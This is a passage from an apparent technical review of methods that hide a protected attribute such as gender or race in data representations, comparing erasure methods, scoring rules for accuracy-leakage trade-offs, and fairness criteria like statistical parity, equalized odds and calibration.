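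Post-processing cannot replace censoring when outsiders receive the data, because it requires knowing each person's group and hides nothing. The two errors can still occur in research on censoring. For example, a method with a larger decoder may have a lower reconstruction error at the same leakage even if its way of hiding S is no better. Comparing the uncensored versions of the methods shows how much of the difference comes from the decoder.

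Leakage results are also comparable only if they come from the same classifiers. Cerrato and colleagues note that papers use different numbers of test classifiers and do not always report the best settings. They built a common testing procedure and applied it to eight methods on six datasets.

### Accuracy minus a penalty

A single score lets researchers rank methods even when their curves cross. Edwards and Storkey used

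score = accuracy − t × parity gap

Both terms describe a classifier that predicts a later task from the representation, so the score doesn't measure reconstruction or what the best adversary could recover. The number t is how many points of accuracy a user would give up to reduce the gap by one point. Zemel and colleagues considered only t = 1, while Edwards and Storkey tried values from 0 to 3.

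They compared their adversarial method with Zemel and colleagues' method on two tasks: predicting income from the Adult census data, with gender as S, and predicting hospital readmission from about 100,000 records of patients with diabetes, with S recording whether the patient was white. They trained each method with 100 random settings. For every value of t, they chose the model with the best validation score and measured its score on test data. They did this for five random splits of each dataset.

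The adversarial method had the higher average score for every t on both datasets. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference excluded zero for most values of t on Adult, but only up to a t of about 2 on the diabetes data. Varying t makes this result more convincing than a comparison at t = 1 alone, although five splits are few for estimating a confidence interval.

Edwards and Storkey's plots stay level over long ranges of t and then jump, because one model remains best until another overtakes it. Zhao and Gordon's results on the Adult data illustrate this. Their network without an adversary scores 84.3 − 18.9t, and their network with an adversary weight of 5 scores 83.4 − 3.2t. The first scores higher than the second until t reaches about 0.06, and lower after that. Always predicting a low income is useless, but it has no parity gap, so it scores 75.4 for every t and beats both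 networks once t exceeds 2.5.

Their network with an adversary weight of 1 does not have the best score at any value of t, but no other setting beats it on both accuracy and parity. A user who needs a gap below 12 points would choose it over the network with a weight of 5 because it is slightly more accurate. A weighted sum can leave out such intermediate settings, while a curve or a cap would include them.

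### Distance to an ideal point

*Fair Enough* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2023) examines a score that combines accuracy and fairness without a user-chosen weight. The score treats the two numbers as coordinates and is the straight-line distance from that point to an ideal point, usually 100 percent on both. A shorter distance is better, and a model that is both more accurate and fairer than another always has the shorter distance.

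The distance describes one model, so researchers still have to choose a setting for each method. Han and colleagues tested how much that choice matters, using four methods to predict which of 28 professions a biography describes. Their fairness score is highest when, within each profession, the model classifies people from four groups correctly at the same rate. The groups are defined by gender and by whether the person's country is wealthy. INLP is the linear method described earlier, and ADV, DADV and A-ADV are adversarial methods. The table gives the distance for models chosen by different rules, followed by the area under each method's curve.

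| How the model was chosen | INLP | ADV | DADV | A-ADV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest distance | 41.9 | 39.0 | 37.9 | **36.9** |
| Highest accuracy | **41.9** | 44.6 | 44.7 | 45.4 |
| Highest fairness | 70.2 | 49.4 | **39.9** | 62.1 |
| Highest fairness within 10 points of the original accuracy | 41.9 | **41.2** | 41.9 | 42.8 |
| No choice: area under the curve (higher is better) | 39.8 | 43.6 | **44.5** | 44.0 |

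Each method ranks first under at least one rule. Under the highest-fairness rule, INLP gets a perfect fairness score on the test data but classifies only 29.8 percent of biographies correctly. Professors make up 29.9 percent of the training data, so the classifier may be predicting "professor" almost every time.

Another choice is where to put the ideal point. Accuracy in this experiment is about 82 percent without any fairness method, so 82 could reasonably replace 100 as the ideal accuracy. Under the shortest-distance rule, ADV has 64.6 percent accuracy and a fairness score of 83.7, while A-ADV has 69.7 and 78.8. Moving the ideal from 100 to 82 percent accuracy reduces ADV's distance from 39.0 to 23.8 and A-ADV's from 36.9 to 24.5, so ADV becomes the closer of the two. Han and colleagues prove that moving the ideal towards higher accuracy favours the more accurate of two models that were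 previously tied.

The distance also depends on scale. Han and colleagues recommend normalising accuracy and fairness if their ranges differ. Normalising is even more important for reconstruction error, because its size depends on the units of the data.

### The area under a curve

Han and colleagues propose scoring each method by the area under its whole trade-off curve, which avoids having to choose a single setting. Moving the ideal point to 100 percent accuracy adds the same amount to every method's area, so it does not change the ranking. In their test, DADV scored 44.5 and A-ADV scored 44.0, and they conclude that DADV is slightly better overall. But the two curves cross, so each method is better in some range.

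The area also includes ranges that nobody would use, such as settings with 30 percent accuracy. Han and colleagues therefore offer a partial version that counts only the part of the curve that meets a minimum accuracy or fairness, but the user again has to choose that minimum.

Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *BLIND*, use a limit on lost accuracy to select models. Their method reduces bias without data on anyone's protected group, so they cannot use fairness to choose its settings. They choose the strongest setting that keeps at least 95 percent of the best accuracy achieved on the task.

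They also report several measures of fairness, because debiasing affects them differently. When they used the method with the language model BERT to predict professions from biographies, accuracy fell from 86.4 to 82.6 percent. The typical gap between women and men in how often the model recognised their profession barely changed, from 0.136 to 0.137. Another measure, of how much the true profession depends on gender among people who received the same prediction, fell from 1.56 to 1.10. Both measures are needed to show that the method improved fairness in one respect but barely affected it in the other.

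### How a weight decides the winner

Methods A and B show how much a single score can depend on its weight. Suppose the score is

error + w × (adversary accuracy − 0.5)

A lower score is better. A scores 0.30 + 0.05w and B scores 0.20 + 0.15w.

| w | Score of A | Score of B | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.325 | 0.275 | B |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.35 | tie |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.50 | A |

The ranking of A and B reverses at w = 1. At that weight, the user would accept 0.01 more error to lower the adversary's accuracy by one percentage point. A is better for someone who cares more about secrecy than that, and B is better for someone who cares less. If a paper reports only the scores at w = 0.5, readers can't compare the methods using a weight that reflects their own priorities.

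The weight at which the ranking flips depends on the units of the data, as the training weights do, and on the measure of leakage. If the score measures leakage by the parity gap implied by the adversary's accuracy, which is twice the advantage over guessing, the ranking flips at w = 0.5.

Setting a cap also involves a choice, because only A qualifies if the adversary's accuracy may not exceed 0.60, and only B qualifies if the error may not exceed 0.25.

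### What a reader needs

To judge a claim that one censoring method improves on another, a reader needs:

- the adversary's right and wrong guesses for each group, and its accuracy on the uncensored representation;
- the types of classifier used as adversaries and how the researchers tuned them;
- the reconstruction error on new records, and the error of an uncensored encoder of the same size;
- both numbers for every run, at several strengths of censoring, for the new method and the old one;
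- the number of settings tried for each method, and the rule and data used to choose among them;
- for a single score, the range of weights over which the new method wins.

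## How large are the losses in recent experiments?

On the benchmark that recent papers use most, hiding gender in short biographies lowers the accuracy of predicting the person's profession by about 6 to 29 points, depending on the method. The experiments were published in 2025 and 2026, and most start from embeddings that a language model has already produced. The loss also varies with the language model, the sample and the adversaries, so a figure from one experiment may not hold in another.

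### The two benchmarks

Researchers remove gender from embeddings of the biographies in *Bias in Bios*, then train a classifier to predict which of 28 professions each person has. About 54 percent of the people are men and 30 percent are professors, so always guessing the most common answer would give those accuracies for gender and profession.

The DIAL benchmark consists of tweets labeled as African-American English or Standard American English. Papers call this label race, but Simai and colleagues point out that it is a proxy based on dialect, and the people tweeting did not report their race. The later task is to predict either a tweet's sentiment (happy or sad) or whether it mentions another user. Standard American English makes up 63 percent of tweets in one version of the sentiment data and half in another, so the majority-class rate differs between versions.

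### LEOPARD: how many directions to keep

In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) hide the protected variable by deleting some directions from an embedding. Their method, LEOPARD, searches for a set of directions in which the groups have nearly the same distribution, as measured by MMD, and keeps only those. The user chooses how many directions to keep (the rank). A two-stage version that first applies LEACE to remove linear traces of the variable hides it better at the same rank.

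The table shows results for the two-stage version on 768-dimensional BERT embeddings of the biographies. FaRM and KRaM are the older nonlinear methods from the tests of the perfect erasure function.

| Method | Directions kept | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original embeddings | 768 | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| LEACE alone | 767 | 98.6% | 79.8% |
| LEOPARD | 500 | 79.7% | 75.5% |
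| LEOPARD | 350 | 67.4% | 72.7% |
| LEOPARD | 250 | 59.7% | 70.1% |
| LEOPARD | 150 | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEOPARD | 50 | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| FaRM | – | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| KRaM | – | 56.4% | 51.4% |

Always guessing "man" is right 53.5 percent of the time in this version of the data. Going from 768 directions to 250 cuts the adversary's advantage over guessing from 46 points to 6 and lowers profession accuracy by 10 points. Going from 150 to 50 cuts the advantage by less than 2 points and lowers profession accuracy by another 11. Erasure below about 150 directions therefore mostly destroys information about professions. Saillenfest and Lemberger suggest setting a limit on leakage and choosing the largest rank that meets it, which is the same idea as Knobbout's cap.

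Some of the loss may be avoidable. The training objective contains no term for preserving information, so if two sets of directions hide gender equally well, it does not favor the one that preserves more information.

The ranking of the methods also depends on the measure of leakage. Saillenfest and Lemberger also report the minimum description length, which is higher when the protected variable is harder for a classifier to learn. FaRM scores 237 kilobits, KRaM 212 and LEOPARD about 193. By this measure FaRM hides gender best, although an adversary predicts gender more accurately after FaRM than after KRaM or LEOPARD with 150 directions.

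LEOPARD does less well on tweets. In a balanced version of the sentiment data, the original embeddings gave 88.0 percent accuracy on race and 75.8 percent on sentiment. FaRM and KRaM both lowered race accuracy to 53.7 percent and kept sentiment accuracy at 73.9 percent. LEOPARD had to delete 285 of 300 directions to bring race accuracy down to 57.2 percent, and sentiment accuracy fell to 70.2 percent. Saillenfest and Lemberger attribute LEOPARD's weaker result to its use of a linear projection, which is limited when an embedding encodes the protected variable nonlinearly. The losses for FaRM and KRaM may be small partly because the embeddings came from a network already fine-tuned to predict sentiment.

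### Obliviator: erasure in many small rounds

In each round of Obliviator, Akbari and colleagues' method, a small neural network encodes the data. Training lowers the HSIC between the network's output and the protected variable, and raises the HSIC between the output and the information to keep: the original embedding, the current round's input and, if available, the labels of the later task. The method then selects functions of the output that correlate strongly with this information but not at all with the protected variable. These functions become the input to the next round.

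Training in rounds matters because a single encoder did not fully hide gender. When Akbari and colleagues trained one with the same loss, accuracy on both gender and profession fell at first, then levelled off and oscillated. In one of these tests, neural-network adversaries predicted gender no better than chance, but a support vector machine, another nonlinear classifier, was right about 80 percent of the time. After the researchers reduced the number of dimensions, the neural networks did about as well, which shows that the encoded data had still contained gender in a form that was hard for a neural network to learn.

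The main results use the strongest of ten adversaries. On fine-tuned embeddings, the best older method left this adversary 12 to 14 points above the majority-class rate. On unmodified BERT embeddings, the gap was 8 points for the biographies, 9 for tweet sentiment and 12 for mentions, and Obliviator nearly closed it on all three.

An 8-point gap on the biographies corresponds to an adversary accuracy of about 62 percent for the best older method. The methods tested included FaRM and KRaM, but Saillenfest and Lemberger measured only 59 percent for FaRM and 56 percent for KRaM on the same benchmark. Differences in training could explain part of the discrepancy, but so could differences in the adversaries, since theirs was one standard type of neural network trained for at most 20 passes through the data.

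Task labels reduce the loss. When Obliviator used them to hid race in the tweets, little accuracy was lost on sentiment or mentions, but without them the loss was clearly visible. Akbari and colleagues explain that HSIC adds many kinds of dependence into one number, so training without labels may sacrifice a weak dependence that matters for the task. Fine-tuning BERT for the task has a similar effect to supplying labels, because it makes the relevant information more prominent in the embedding. In both cases, the researchers knew the task in advance. The results without fine-tuning or labels are more relevant to a data owner who does not know how recipients will use the data.

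### Training on reconstruction

Simai and colleagues use no task labels and train without an adversary. Their encoder produces a code of 512 numbers, and their decoder receives both the code and the protected variable. The training loss is the decoder's error plus a weight times the HSIC between the code and the protected variable.

The experiment compared the method with Obliviator on biographies, using embeddings from BERT and three other language models. Before erasure, classifiers predicted gender with at least 99.4 percent accuracy from the BERT, DeepSeek and LLaMA embeddings. The Obliviator column covers versions with and without task labels.

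| Embeddings | Profession accuracy before | Gender accuracy after | Profession accuracy after, new method | Profession accuracy after, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 80.5% | about 56% | about 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | – | about 58% | about 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 84.8% | about 57% | 76.3% | 50–70% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 83.4% | about 63% | about 81% | 66–74% |

On BERT, the new method loses about 6 points of profession accuracy, while Obliviator loses about 20 with labels and 25 without. Much of the loss from earlier methods was therefore avoidable. The small loss on LLaMA is not comparable with the others, because the adversary's accuracy there is still 9 points above the majority-class rate.

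Censoring strength affects accuracy much as rank does in LEOPARD. With BERT and an HSIC weight between 0.1 and 0.5, profession accuracy is 76 to 77 percent. At a weight of 5, it is 72.3 percent and gender accuracy is 54.7 percent, within a point of guessing. Raising the weight further hides little more about gender. Increasing training from 200 to 500 passes has a similar effect, lowering gender accuracy from 60.4 to 54.7 percent and profession accuracy from 76.3 to 72.3 percent.

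These results are probably a little optimistic. Simai and colleagues trained five versions of each method and reported the one with the largest total difference between task accuracy and leakage. This favours methods whose results vary more between runs.

They also attacked their representations with other classifiers. On the biographies, the strongest predicted gender with 56.8 percent accuracy, about 3 points above guessing. On the tweets about mentions, a neural network predicted race with only 52.9 percent accuracy, but a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the labels of the most similar records, reached 57.3 percent. The groups in that dataset are the same size, so a decision based on these representations could have a parity gap of about 15 points.

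Simai and colleagues detected the remaining dependence with a permutation test, which needs no classifier. The test compares the HSIC of the real data with its values after shuffling the race labels. They ran it on 20 separate samples of tweets at each of several sizes. With 1,000 tweets per sample, the test always detected dependence in the original embeddings but never in the censored mention data. With 5,000 tweets, it detected dependence in the censored data in 13 of the 20 samples. The method therefore hides race well from someone with a small dataset, but it does not make the representation independent of race.

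### Is the loss a fact about the model or about the world?

Akbari and colleagues found that the loss depends on which language model produced the embeddings. Obliviator performed similarly on GPT-2 and BERT, but kept more profession accuracy on LLaMA and DeepSeek. They describe the loss on DeepSeek as mild when Obliviator has task labels. They conclude that the trade-off reflects the dependencies a particular model has learned, and "not necessarily an inherent real-world link" between gender and profession.

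The biographies and labels were the same in every case, so they can't be the cause of the difference between models. More capable models may separate gender from profession more cleanly, which would let an encoder remove gender and keep profession. This would move the data-space limit that Dehdashtian and colleagues defined closer to the label-space limit.

The evidence for this explanation is limited. The models differ in other ways, including embedding size (768 numbers for BERT and 4,096 for DeepSeek). Simai and colleagues also found a much larger loss when they ran Obliviator on DeepSeek. Profession accuracy was at most about 70 percent once gender accuracy had fallen to 57 percent, compared with 84.8 percent originally. With their own method, DeepSeek ended with slightly higher accuracy than BERT but had lost about 2 points more.

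A better model also cannot remove the loss that comes from the labels. Most professions in the biographies have more of one gender than the other, and these different base rates guarantee some errors once gender is completely hidden. The minimum number of errors depends on the dataset, and it may be different for the whole workforce because the biographies came from the web.

In another experiment, Akbari and colleagues tested the effect of the dataset by keeping the language model the same and changing how strongly race was associated with sentiment in the tweets. In the most skewed sample, 80 percent of happy tweets and 20 percent of sad ones were in African-American English. The table gives sentiment accuracy before erasure and at three stages during it.

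| Happy tweets in African-American English | Before erasure | Race accuracy at 75% | Race accuracy at 65% | Race accuracy at 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4% | 75.3% | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| 60% | 75.6% | 74.7% | 72.9% | 69.6% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 73.9% | 68.8% | 62.8% |
| 80% | 72.4% | 70.4% | 64.1% | 57.8% |

The loss rises from 1 point in the balanced sample to 15 in the most skewed one. Akbari and colleagues attribute this to a biased estimate of HSIC, but race and sentiment are also associated within the skewed sample. If happy and sad tweets are equally common, 80 percent of the tweets in African-American English are happy, compared with 20 percent of the others. By the base-rate bound, a predictor that satisfies parity on such data has error rates that add up to at least 60 points across the two groups, so its accuracy is at most 70 percent. An encoder trained on this sample has to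 remove much of the information about sentiment, even if race and sentiment are unrelated among tweets in general. Data owners can avoid this part of the loss by training the encoder on a representative sample.

The loss can also be confined to the information that overlaps with the protected variable. In Simai and colleagues' simulation with three independent numbers, only the number linked to the protected variable became harder to recover. That number was mixed with noise to produce a score, and the protected variable recorded which quarter of the scores each case fell into. Most of the information about the number survived erasure when the number and the score had a correlation of 0.5, but little of it could survive at a correlation of 1. For someone who receives only the representation, the minimum loss, calculated from the between-group variance, is 22 percent of the number's variance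 at a correlation of 0.5 and 86 percent at a correlation of 1.

In real data, the protected variable is rarely so cleanly separated from the rest. When Simai and colleagues tried to hide whether a text prompt was toxic, they found that they could predict toxicity from the prompt's topic alone with 71.4 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Any method that fully preserves the topic of those prompts therefore lets an adversary predict toxicity with at least 71.4 percent accuracy.

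### Images and tables

Studies of images show the same dependence on association. He et al. applied LEACE to embeddings of celebrity photographs from four image models, using 85 pairs of attributes. In each pair, one attribute was the variable to hide and the other was the one to predict afterward. They derived a formula that uses statistics of the original embeddings to predict how much worse a linear classifier would perform, and its predictions tracked the measured losses.

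They also tested a less demanding kind of erasure on chest X-rays. It removes the difference between patients with and without a chest tube who have the same diagnosis, rather than the overall difference between the two groups. This recovered most of the accuracy that a linear classifier for collapsed lungs had lost under LEACE, because it lets recipients still infer something about the tube from the diagnosis.

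*Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training* (Klein and Nabi, 2025) reports a much smaller loss on celebrity photographs. Klein and Nabi wanted to preserve attributes such as smiling and hide which of 10,177 people a photograph showed. Their encoder divides its output into a part for the attributes and a part for private information, and they discard the private part after training. Adding an adversary during training lowered accuracy at identifying the person from 75.1 percent to under 1 percent, while average accuracy on the attributes fell from 91 to 90 percent. A larger adversary raised identification accuracy from 0.7 to 0.9 percent, still far above the 0.01 percent expected from random guessing.

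The average combines attributes with different losses. Accuracy fell much more for attributes closely tied to identity, such as gender and facial features, than for expressions. The range of scores is also narrow, because an encoder trained only to rebuild the photographs already achieved 88 percent accuracy on the attributes.

In the same paper, Klein and Nabi also report results on CIFAR-100, a set of small images. The encoder had to preserve which of 20 broad categories an image belonged to and hide which of 100 specific classes it showed. Accuracy was 82 percent on the categories and 16 percent on the classes, and the paper gives 1 percent as the ideal for the adversary. Each category contains five classes, so an adversary that identifies the category 82 percent of the time and then guesses among its classes will get the class right about 16 percent of the time. The encoder therefore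 hid about as much as it could while preserving the category.

In one reported experiment on the Adult census data, an adversary predicted gender with 62 percent accuracy under the new method, compared with 65 to 68 percent under older methods, when income was predicted with 85 percent accuracy. Always guessing "man" is right about 67 percent of the time. The adversary did worse than that under the new method, so its lower accuracy doesn't show that the new method hides gender better.

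*Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) applies adversarial training to a model that can make predictions on new tables without being retrained for each one. On census income data, a linear classifier's AUROC for the protected attribute fell from 0.746 with an ordinary model to 0.542 with the adversarially trained one. This is close to the chance level of 0.5, but a nonlinear classifier might still predict the attribute more accurately.

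### What accuracy on one task leaves out

Most of these experiments measure how much information survives by testing accuracy on one later task. Simai and colleagues do this in their main comparison, even though they train their encoder on reconstruction error. Klein and Nabi also train some models to rebuild photographs, but in their main results they show the rebuilt faces only as pictures. One exception is the tests of the perfect erasure function, which measured how well a neural network could rebuild the embeddings.

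Profession accuracy doesn't measure how well a censored biography would work for other purposes, such as finding people with similar careers. Saillenfest and Lemberger came closer to a general measure when they removed gender from GloVe word embeddings. For each word, they found the nearest half of the dataset before and after erasure, and calculated how much the two halves overlapped. They also checked whether similarity between embeddings still matched human ratings of word similarity. Gender had three values: male-biased, female-biased and neutral.

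| Method | Gender accuracy | Neighbourhood overlap | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original embeddings | 100% | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| FaRM | 36.4% | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| KRaM | 36.1% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| LEOPARD, one stage, 75 directions | 39.7% | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| LEOPARD, two stages, 125 directions | 36.3% | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Guessing or random neighbours | 33.3% | 0.50 | – |

Two-stage LEOPARD preserves the most by both measures. The one-stage version has almost the same overlap but the lowest correlation with human ratings, so even two general measures can give conflicting results about what an encoder has kept. Reconstruction error would be easy to add, because for an orthogonal projection it equals the variance in the deleted directions.

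Simai and colleagues report reconstruction errors of 0.0058 for BERT, 0.0014 for DeepSeek and 0.0643 for LLaMA in a separate test of the decoder. These errors are hard to compare because the embeddings may differ in scale. The table also has no measure of how well an adversary could predict gender from the code, so readers cannot place the errors on a trade-off curve.

In the same test, when the decoder received a single gender label for everyone, a new classifier predicted professions from the rebuilt BERT embeddings with 80.0 percent accuracy. A constant label adds no information, so the code must have contained enough to reach 80 percent. Yet classifiers that used the code directly reached only about 74 percent in the main experiment. Either the decoder test used weaker censoring, or those classifiers missed information about professions that the code still contained. The second explanation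 has some support, since even the weakest censoring gave only 76 to 77 percent when the classifier used the code directly. If that explanation is correct, the true loss on BERT is smaller than 6 points, but an adversary using the rebuilt embeddings might also find more about gender.

In a test with the language model Qwen2.5-7B, reconstruction lowered a task classifier's accuracy only slightly but made generated text unusable. Simai and colleagues passed the model's internal embeddings through their encoder and decoder without changing the protected variable, toxicity. The classifier's accuracy at identifying a prompt's topic fell from 52.0 to 49.1 percent. They used perplexity to measure the damage to text generated from the rebuilt embeddings. Perplexity is higher when a text is less probable under the original model. With a code of 512 numbers, it rose from 3.4 to about 2,800 when they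 also changed toxicity, and they report the same kind of collapse without that change. They attribute the collapse to reconstruction error, which accumulates with each word the model generates. With a code of 2,048 numbers and training on more positions in each prompt, perplexity fell to 10.9.

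## Does hiding the variable make later decisions fair?

When a representation Z is independent of the protected variable S, any decision made from Z alone satisfies statistical parity, whatever the decision-maker intends. Dwork and colleagues add that knowing the decision, such as which offer someone received, then does not help anyone guess that person's group.

The guarantee does not cover a lender that combines Z with its own data, because two columns that each reveal nothing about gender can together reveal it completely. It also applies only to the groups that S defines, so when S is gender, a lender could approve half the women and half the men while rejecting every mother.

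### Equal approval rates, unequal mistakes

Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for loans, and half of each group would repay. An encoder gives every applicant one of two codes:

| | Women who would repay | Women who would default | Men who would repay | Men who would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code A | 25 | 25 | 45 | 5 |
| Code B | 25 | 25 | 5 | 45 |

Half the women and half the men have code A, so the code is independent of gender. A lender that approves everyone with code A therefore satisfies parity. But it rejects 25 of the 50 women who would repay and 5 of the 50 men who would, because the code predicts repayment well for men but no better than chance for women. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, by Hardt, Price and Srebro, warns that this can happen unintentionally when there is little training data about one group.

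Two other conditions detect the problem. *Equalized odds* requires the decision to be independent of S among people with the same outcome Y. The lender must approve the same share of each group among people who would repay, and the same share of each group among people who would default. Equal opportunity requires only the first of these. In the example, the lender approves 50 percent of women and 90 percent of men who would repay, and 50 percent of women and 10 percent of men who would default.

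*Calibration* within groups requires a score to mean the same thing in every group. If a score stands for a 70 percent chance of repayment, 70 percent of the people with that score in each group should repay. Code A fails this condition because 50 percent of the women with it would repay, compared with 90 percent of the men.

The lender cannot correct the decision using the code alone. If it approves code A with probability a and code B with probability b, its approval rate among people who would repay is 0.5a + 0.5b for women and 0.9a + 0.1b for men. These rates are equal only if a = b, which means the lender ignores the code. The lender would not notice the problem from its repayment records, where 70 percent of people with code A and 30 percent with code B would repay. To see the difference, it would need to know each applicant's gender, which the encoder has hidden.

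If the groups' base rates differ, parity and equalized odds conflict. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares who would repay. Under equalized odds, the lender approves the same share t of those who would repay in each group, and the same share f of those who would default. The parity gap is then the size of

(t − f)(p₁ − p₂)

This is zero only if t = f, which means the decision is unrelated to repayment. Calibration fails too, because if every code were equally common in both groups and had the same repayment rate in both, the groups' overall repayment rates would have to match. When base rates differ, hiding S completely therefore rules out both calibration and any useful decision that satisfies equalized odds.

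Calibration and equalized odds can also conflict, as Hardt and colleagues note, citing a proof by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan. Suppose 80 percent of people with code A and 20 percent of people with code B would repay, among women and men alike, but 75 of 100 men and only 25 of 100 women have code A. Approving everyone with code A accepts 60 of the 65 men who would repay (92 percent) and 20 of the 35 women who would (57 percent).

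### Arguments for and against parity

The main moral argument for parity is that past injustice shaped the data, so a lender that reproduces the recorded differences perpetuates that injustice. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) gives the example of groups whose education or income differs because of societal discrimination, and traces statistical parity to the assumption that the groups are fundamentally equal. Wick and colleagues made a similar assumption about true labels in their simulations.

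Dwork and colleagues describe a related argument for affirmative action. When people have unequal access to resources, some cannot develop their potential, and a measure of merit may miss it. Under this argument, the strongest members of a disadvantaged group should count as similar to the strongest members of the other group, even if their recorded scores are lower.

But Dwork and colleagues consider parity too weak by itself, and give examples in which it holds and the result is still "blatantly unfair" to individuals. In one, a group steers its most talented students into engineering and its less talented ones into finance, while the other group does the opposite. Because it ignores group membership, an employer that recruits equal shares of both groups from finance hires the first group's less talented students. In another, an employer picks unqualified members of a group so that their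 failure will seem to justify future discrimination.

Their own principle is that similar people should receive similar treatment:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here d(x, y) measures, from 0 to 1, how different two people are for the purpose of the decision, and D measures how different their chances of each outcome are. If two applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances of approval may differ by at most 10 percentage points. Like parity, this property carries over from the data owner's encoding to any decision that a vendor computes from the encoding alone. The owner can therefore restrain an untrusted vendor without necessarily hiding S.

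How close this principle brings decisions to parity depends on how far apart the groups are. Dwork and colleagues measure this distance as the average distance one group's members would have to move for the group's distribution to match the other's. They prove that it equals the largest parity gap a decision can have while treating similar people similarly. At a distance of 0.2, the gap can reach 20 percentage points. Forcing the gap to zero would mean treating some dissimilar people alike or some similar people differently.

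Treating similar people similarly can also leave a group unprotected. In Dwork and colleagues' example, a minority makes up a tenth of the population, and nine in ten of its members have low credit scores, compared with one in ten of everyone else. A lender hostile to the minority could show an insulting advertisement to everyone with a low score. This would treat people with similar scores identically but drive away most of the minority and few of the others. Dwork and colleagues therefore propose a compromise that requires parity between groups and similar treatment within each group. It would protect the best-qualified women from a lender that fills its quota with less qualified women, but it would treat some similar people in different groups differently.

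The biggest practical difficulty is obtaining d, the measure of how similar two people are. Dwork and colleagues concede this and suggest that a regulator or civil rights organisation could propose a measure for public debate. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) objects that similarity changes with the context and that the rule compares only people who are similar. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) reduces the difficulty by requiring similar treatment only for similar subpopulations, which needs a small number of random samples of d. Someone still has to supply those samples, and people who disagree about past injustice will probably disagree about the samples too.

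### Error rates and the lender's profit

Hardt and colleagues object to parity because it allows outcomes like the one with codes A and B. They also object because it rules out a perfect predictor when base rates differ, whereas equalized odds and equal opportunity allow one.

The comparison used 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, with race as the protected variable. The hypothetical lender makes money on borrowers who have at least an 82 percent chance of avoiding default. The table gives the lender's profit as a share of the maximum, which the lender reaches by choosing the most profitable score cut-off for each race.

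| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One cut-off for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Statistical parity | 69.8% |

With one cut-off for everyone, Black applicants who would not default had a much harder time qualifying than others who would not default. Under parity, they had an easier time. Equal opportunity removed the difference and cost the lender less than a quarter of the profit that parity did. Equalized odds cost more than equal opportunity because the scores predicted default best for white applicants, but the lender had to classify every group as poorly as the group whose defaults were hardest to predict.

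Under equal opportunity and equalized odds, the lender is worse off when its predictions are poor, and Hardt and colleagues argue that this gives it a reason to collect better data. With a single cut-off, the harm falls on a small group that the lender misjudges, and the group can do nothing about it. However, Hardt and colleagues' post-processing method needs each applicant's group, so a lender that receives only a censored representation cannot use it.

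Error rates also cannot show whether a difference is unjust. Hardt and colleagues construct two cases with identical statistics for the score, the group and the outcome. In one, the score combines a relevant record, such as past financial activity, with a proxy for race, such as the languages spoken at home. In the other, the score is wealth, which alone determines the chance of repayment. Any test that uses only those statistics, including a test of parity, must give the same result for both. Choosing a fairness condition therefore requires knowing what caused the difference. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) similarly criticises methods that reduce a measured disparity without considering its causes, and warns that enforced parity could do long-term harm.

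### Using the protected variable openly

Some methods use S to train a classifier for equal approval rates but withhold S when it makes decisions. In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) argue that such a classifier still treats groups differently, through proxies, and does so badly.

They demonstrate this with artificial hiring data in which women average 5 years of experience and men 11, and women tend to have longer hair. Past employers considered only experience. A group-blind method nearly equalized hiring rates by favouring long hair. It rejected several women with more than 12 years of experience because their hair was short, and hired some less experienced men because theirs was long.

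In a second test, the researchers took about 9,000 real applications to a master's program in computer science and changed the labels of a quarter of the admitted women to "rejected". The other columns were weak predictors of gender (an AUROC of 0.59). The same method moved 43 applicants from admission to rejection. Five were women, all of whom resembled male applicants in their other features. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* points out that such a method would favour applicants to subfields that more women have historically chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over applicants to machine learning, which could amplify the injustice the method is meant to reduce.

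The open alternative is to rank people by their probability of success and use a separate cut-off for each group. Lipton and colleagues prove that this is at least as accurate as any group-blind rule with the same selection rates, and that it never passes over a better-qualified woman for a less qualified one. They compared the two approaches on five public datasets. The figures below give the protected group's selection rate as a percentage of the other group's, so 100 means parity.

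| Dataset | No fairness method | Group-blind method | Separate cut-offs, same accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 31 | 29 | 53 |
| Marketing | 82 | 102 | 100 |
| Credit default | 88 | 85 | 100 |
| Employee attrition | 65 | 69 | 100 |
| Customer attrition | 49 | 84 | 100 |

Separate cut-offs came much closer to parity than the group-blind method did on four datasets, and both approaches reached parity on the marketing data. The comparison covers only one group-blind method. That method relies on approximations, and it lowered accuracy on the credit data from 82 to 74 percent. The proof is more general, but it assumes that the true probabilities are known, and these are hard to estimate from small or unrepresentative samples.

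The same choice arises for an encoder. Without access to gender, the encoder must use clues such as hair length to decide how to alter each record, so it may understate the experience of short-haired women. With access, it could replace years of experience with each person's rank within their own gender. Those ranks are independent of gender, and applying a single cut-off to them amounts to applying a separate experience cut-off for each gender. The data owner uses gender directly to compute the ranks, but the employer never sees it. Lipton and colleagues note that US law forbids disparate treatment, but that lawyers debate whether the ban covers every rule that formally differs by group.

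### Whose records lose the most

Hiding S can also damage one group's records more than another's, and an average error does not show the difference. Suppose a tenth of a lender's customers belong to a minority whose average income differs from everyone else's by 10. The smallest change that makes income uncorrelated with S shifts both groups' average incomes to the overall average. Each minority customer's income moves by 9 and everyone else's by 1, so the squared errors are 81 and 1. The average squared error, which a paper would report, is 9.

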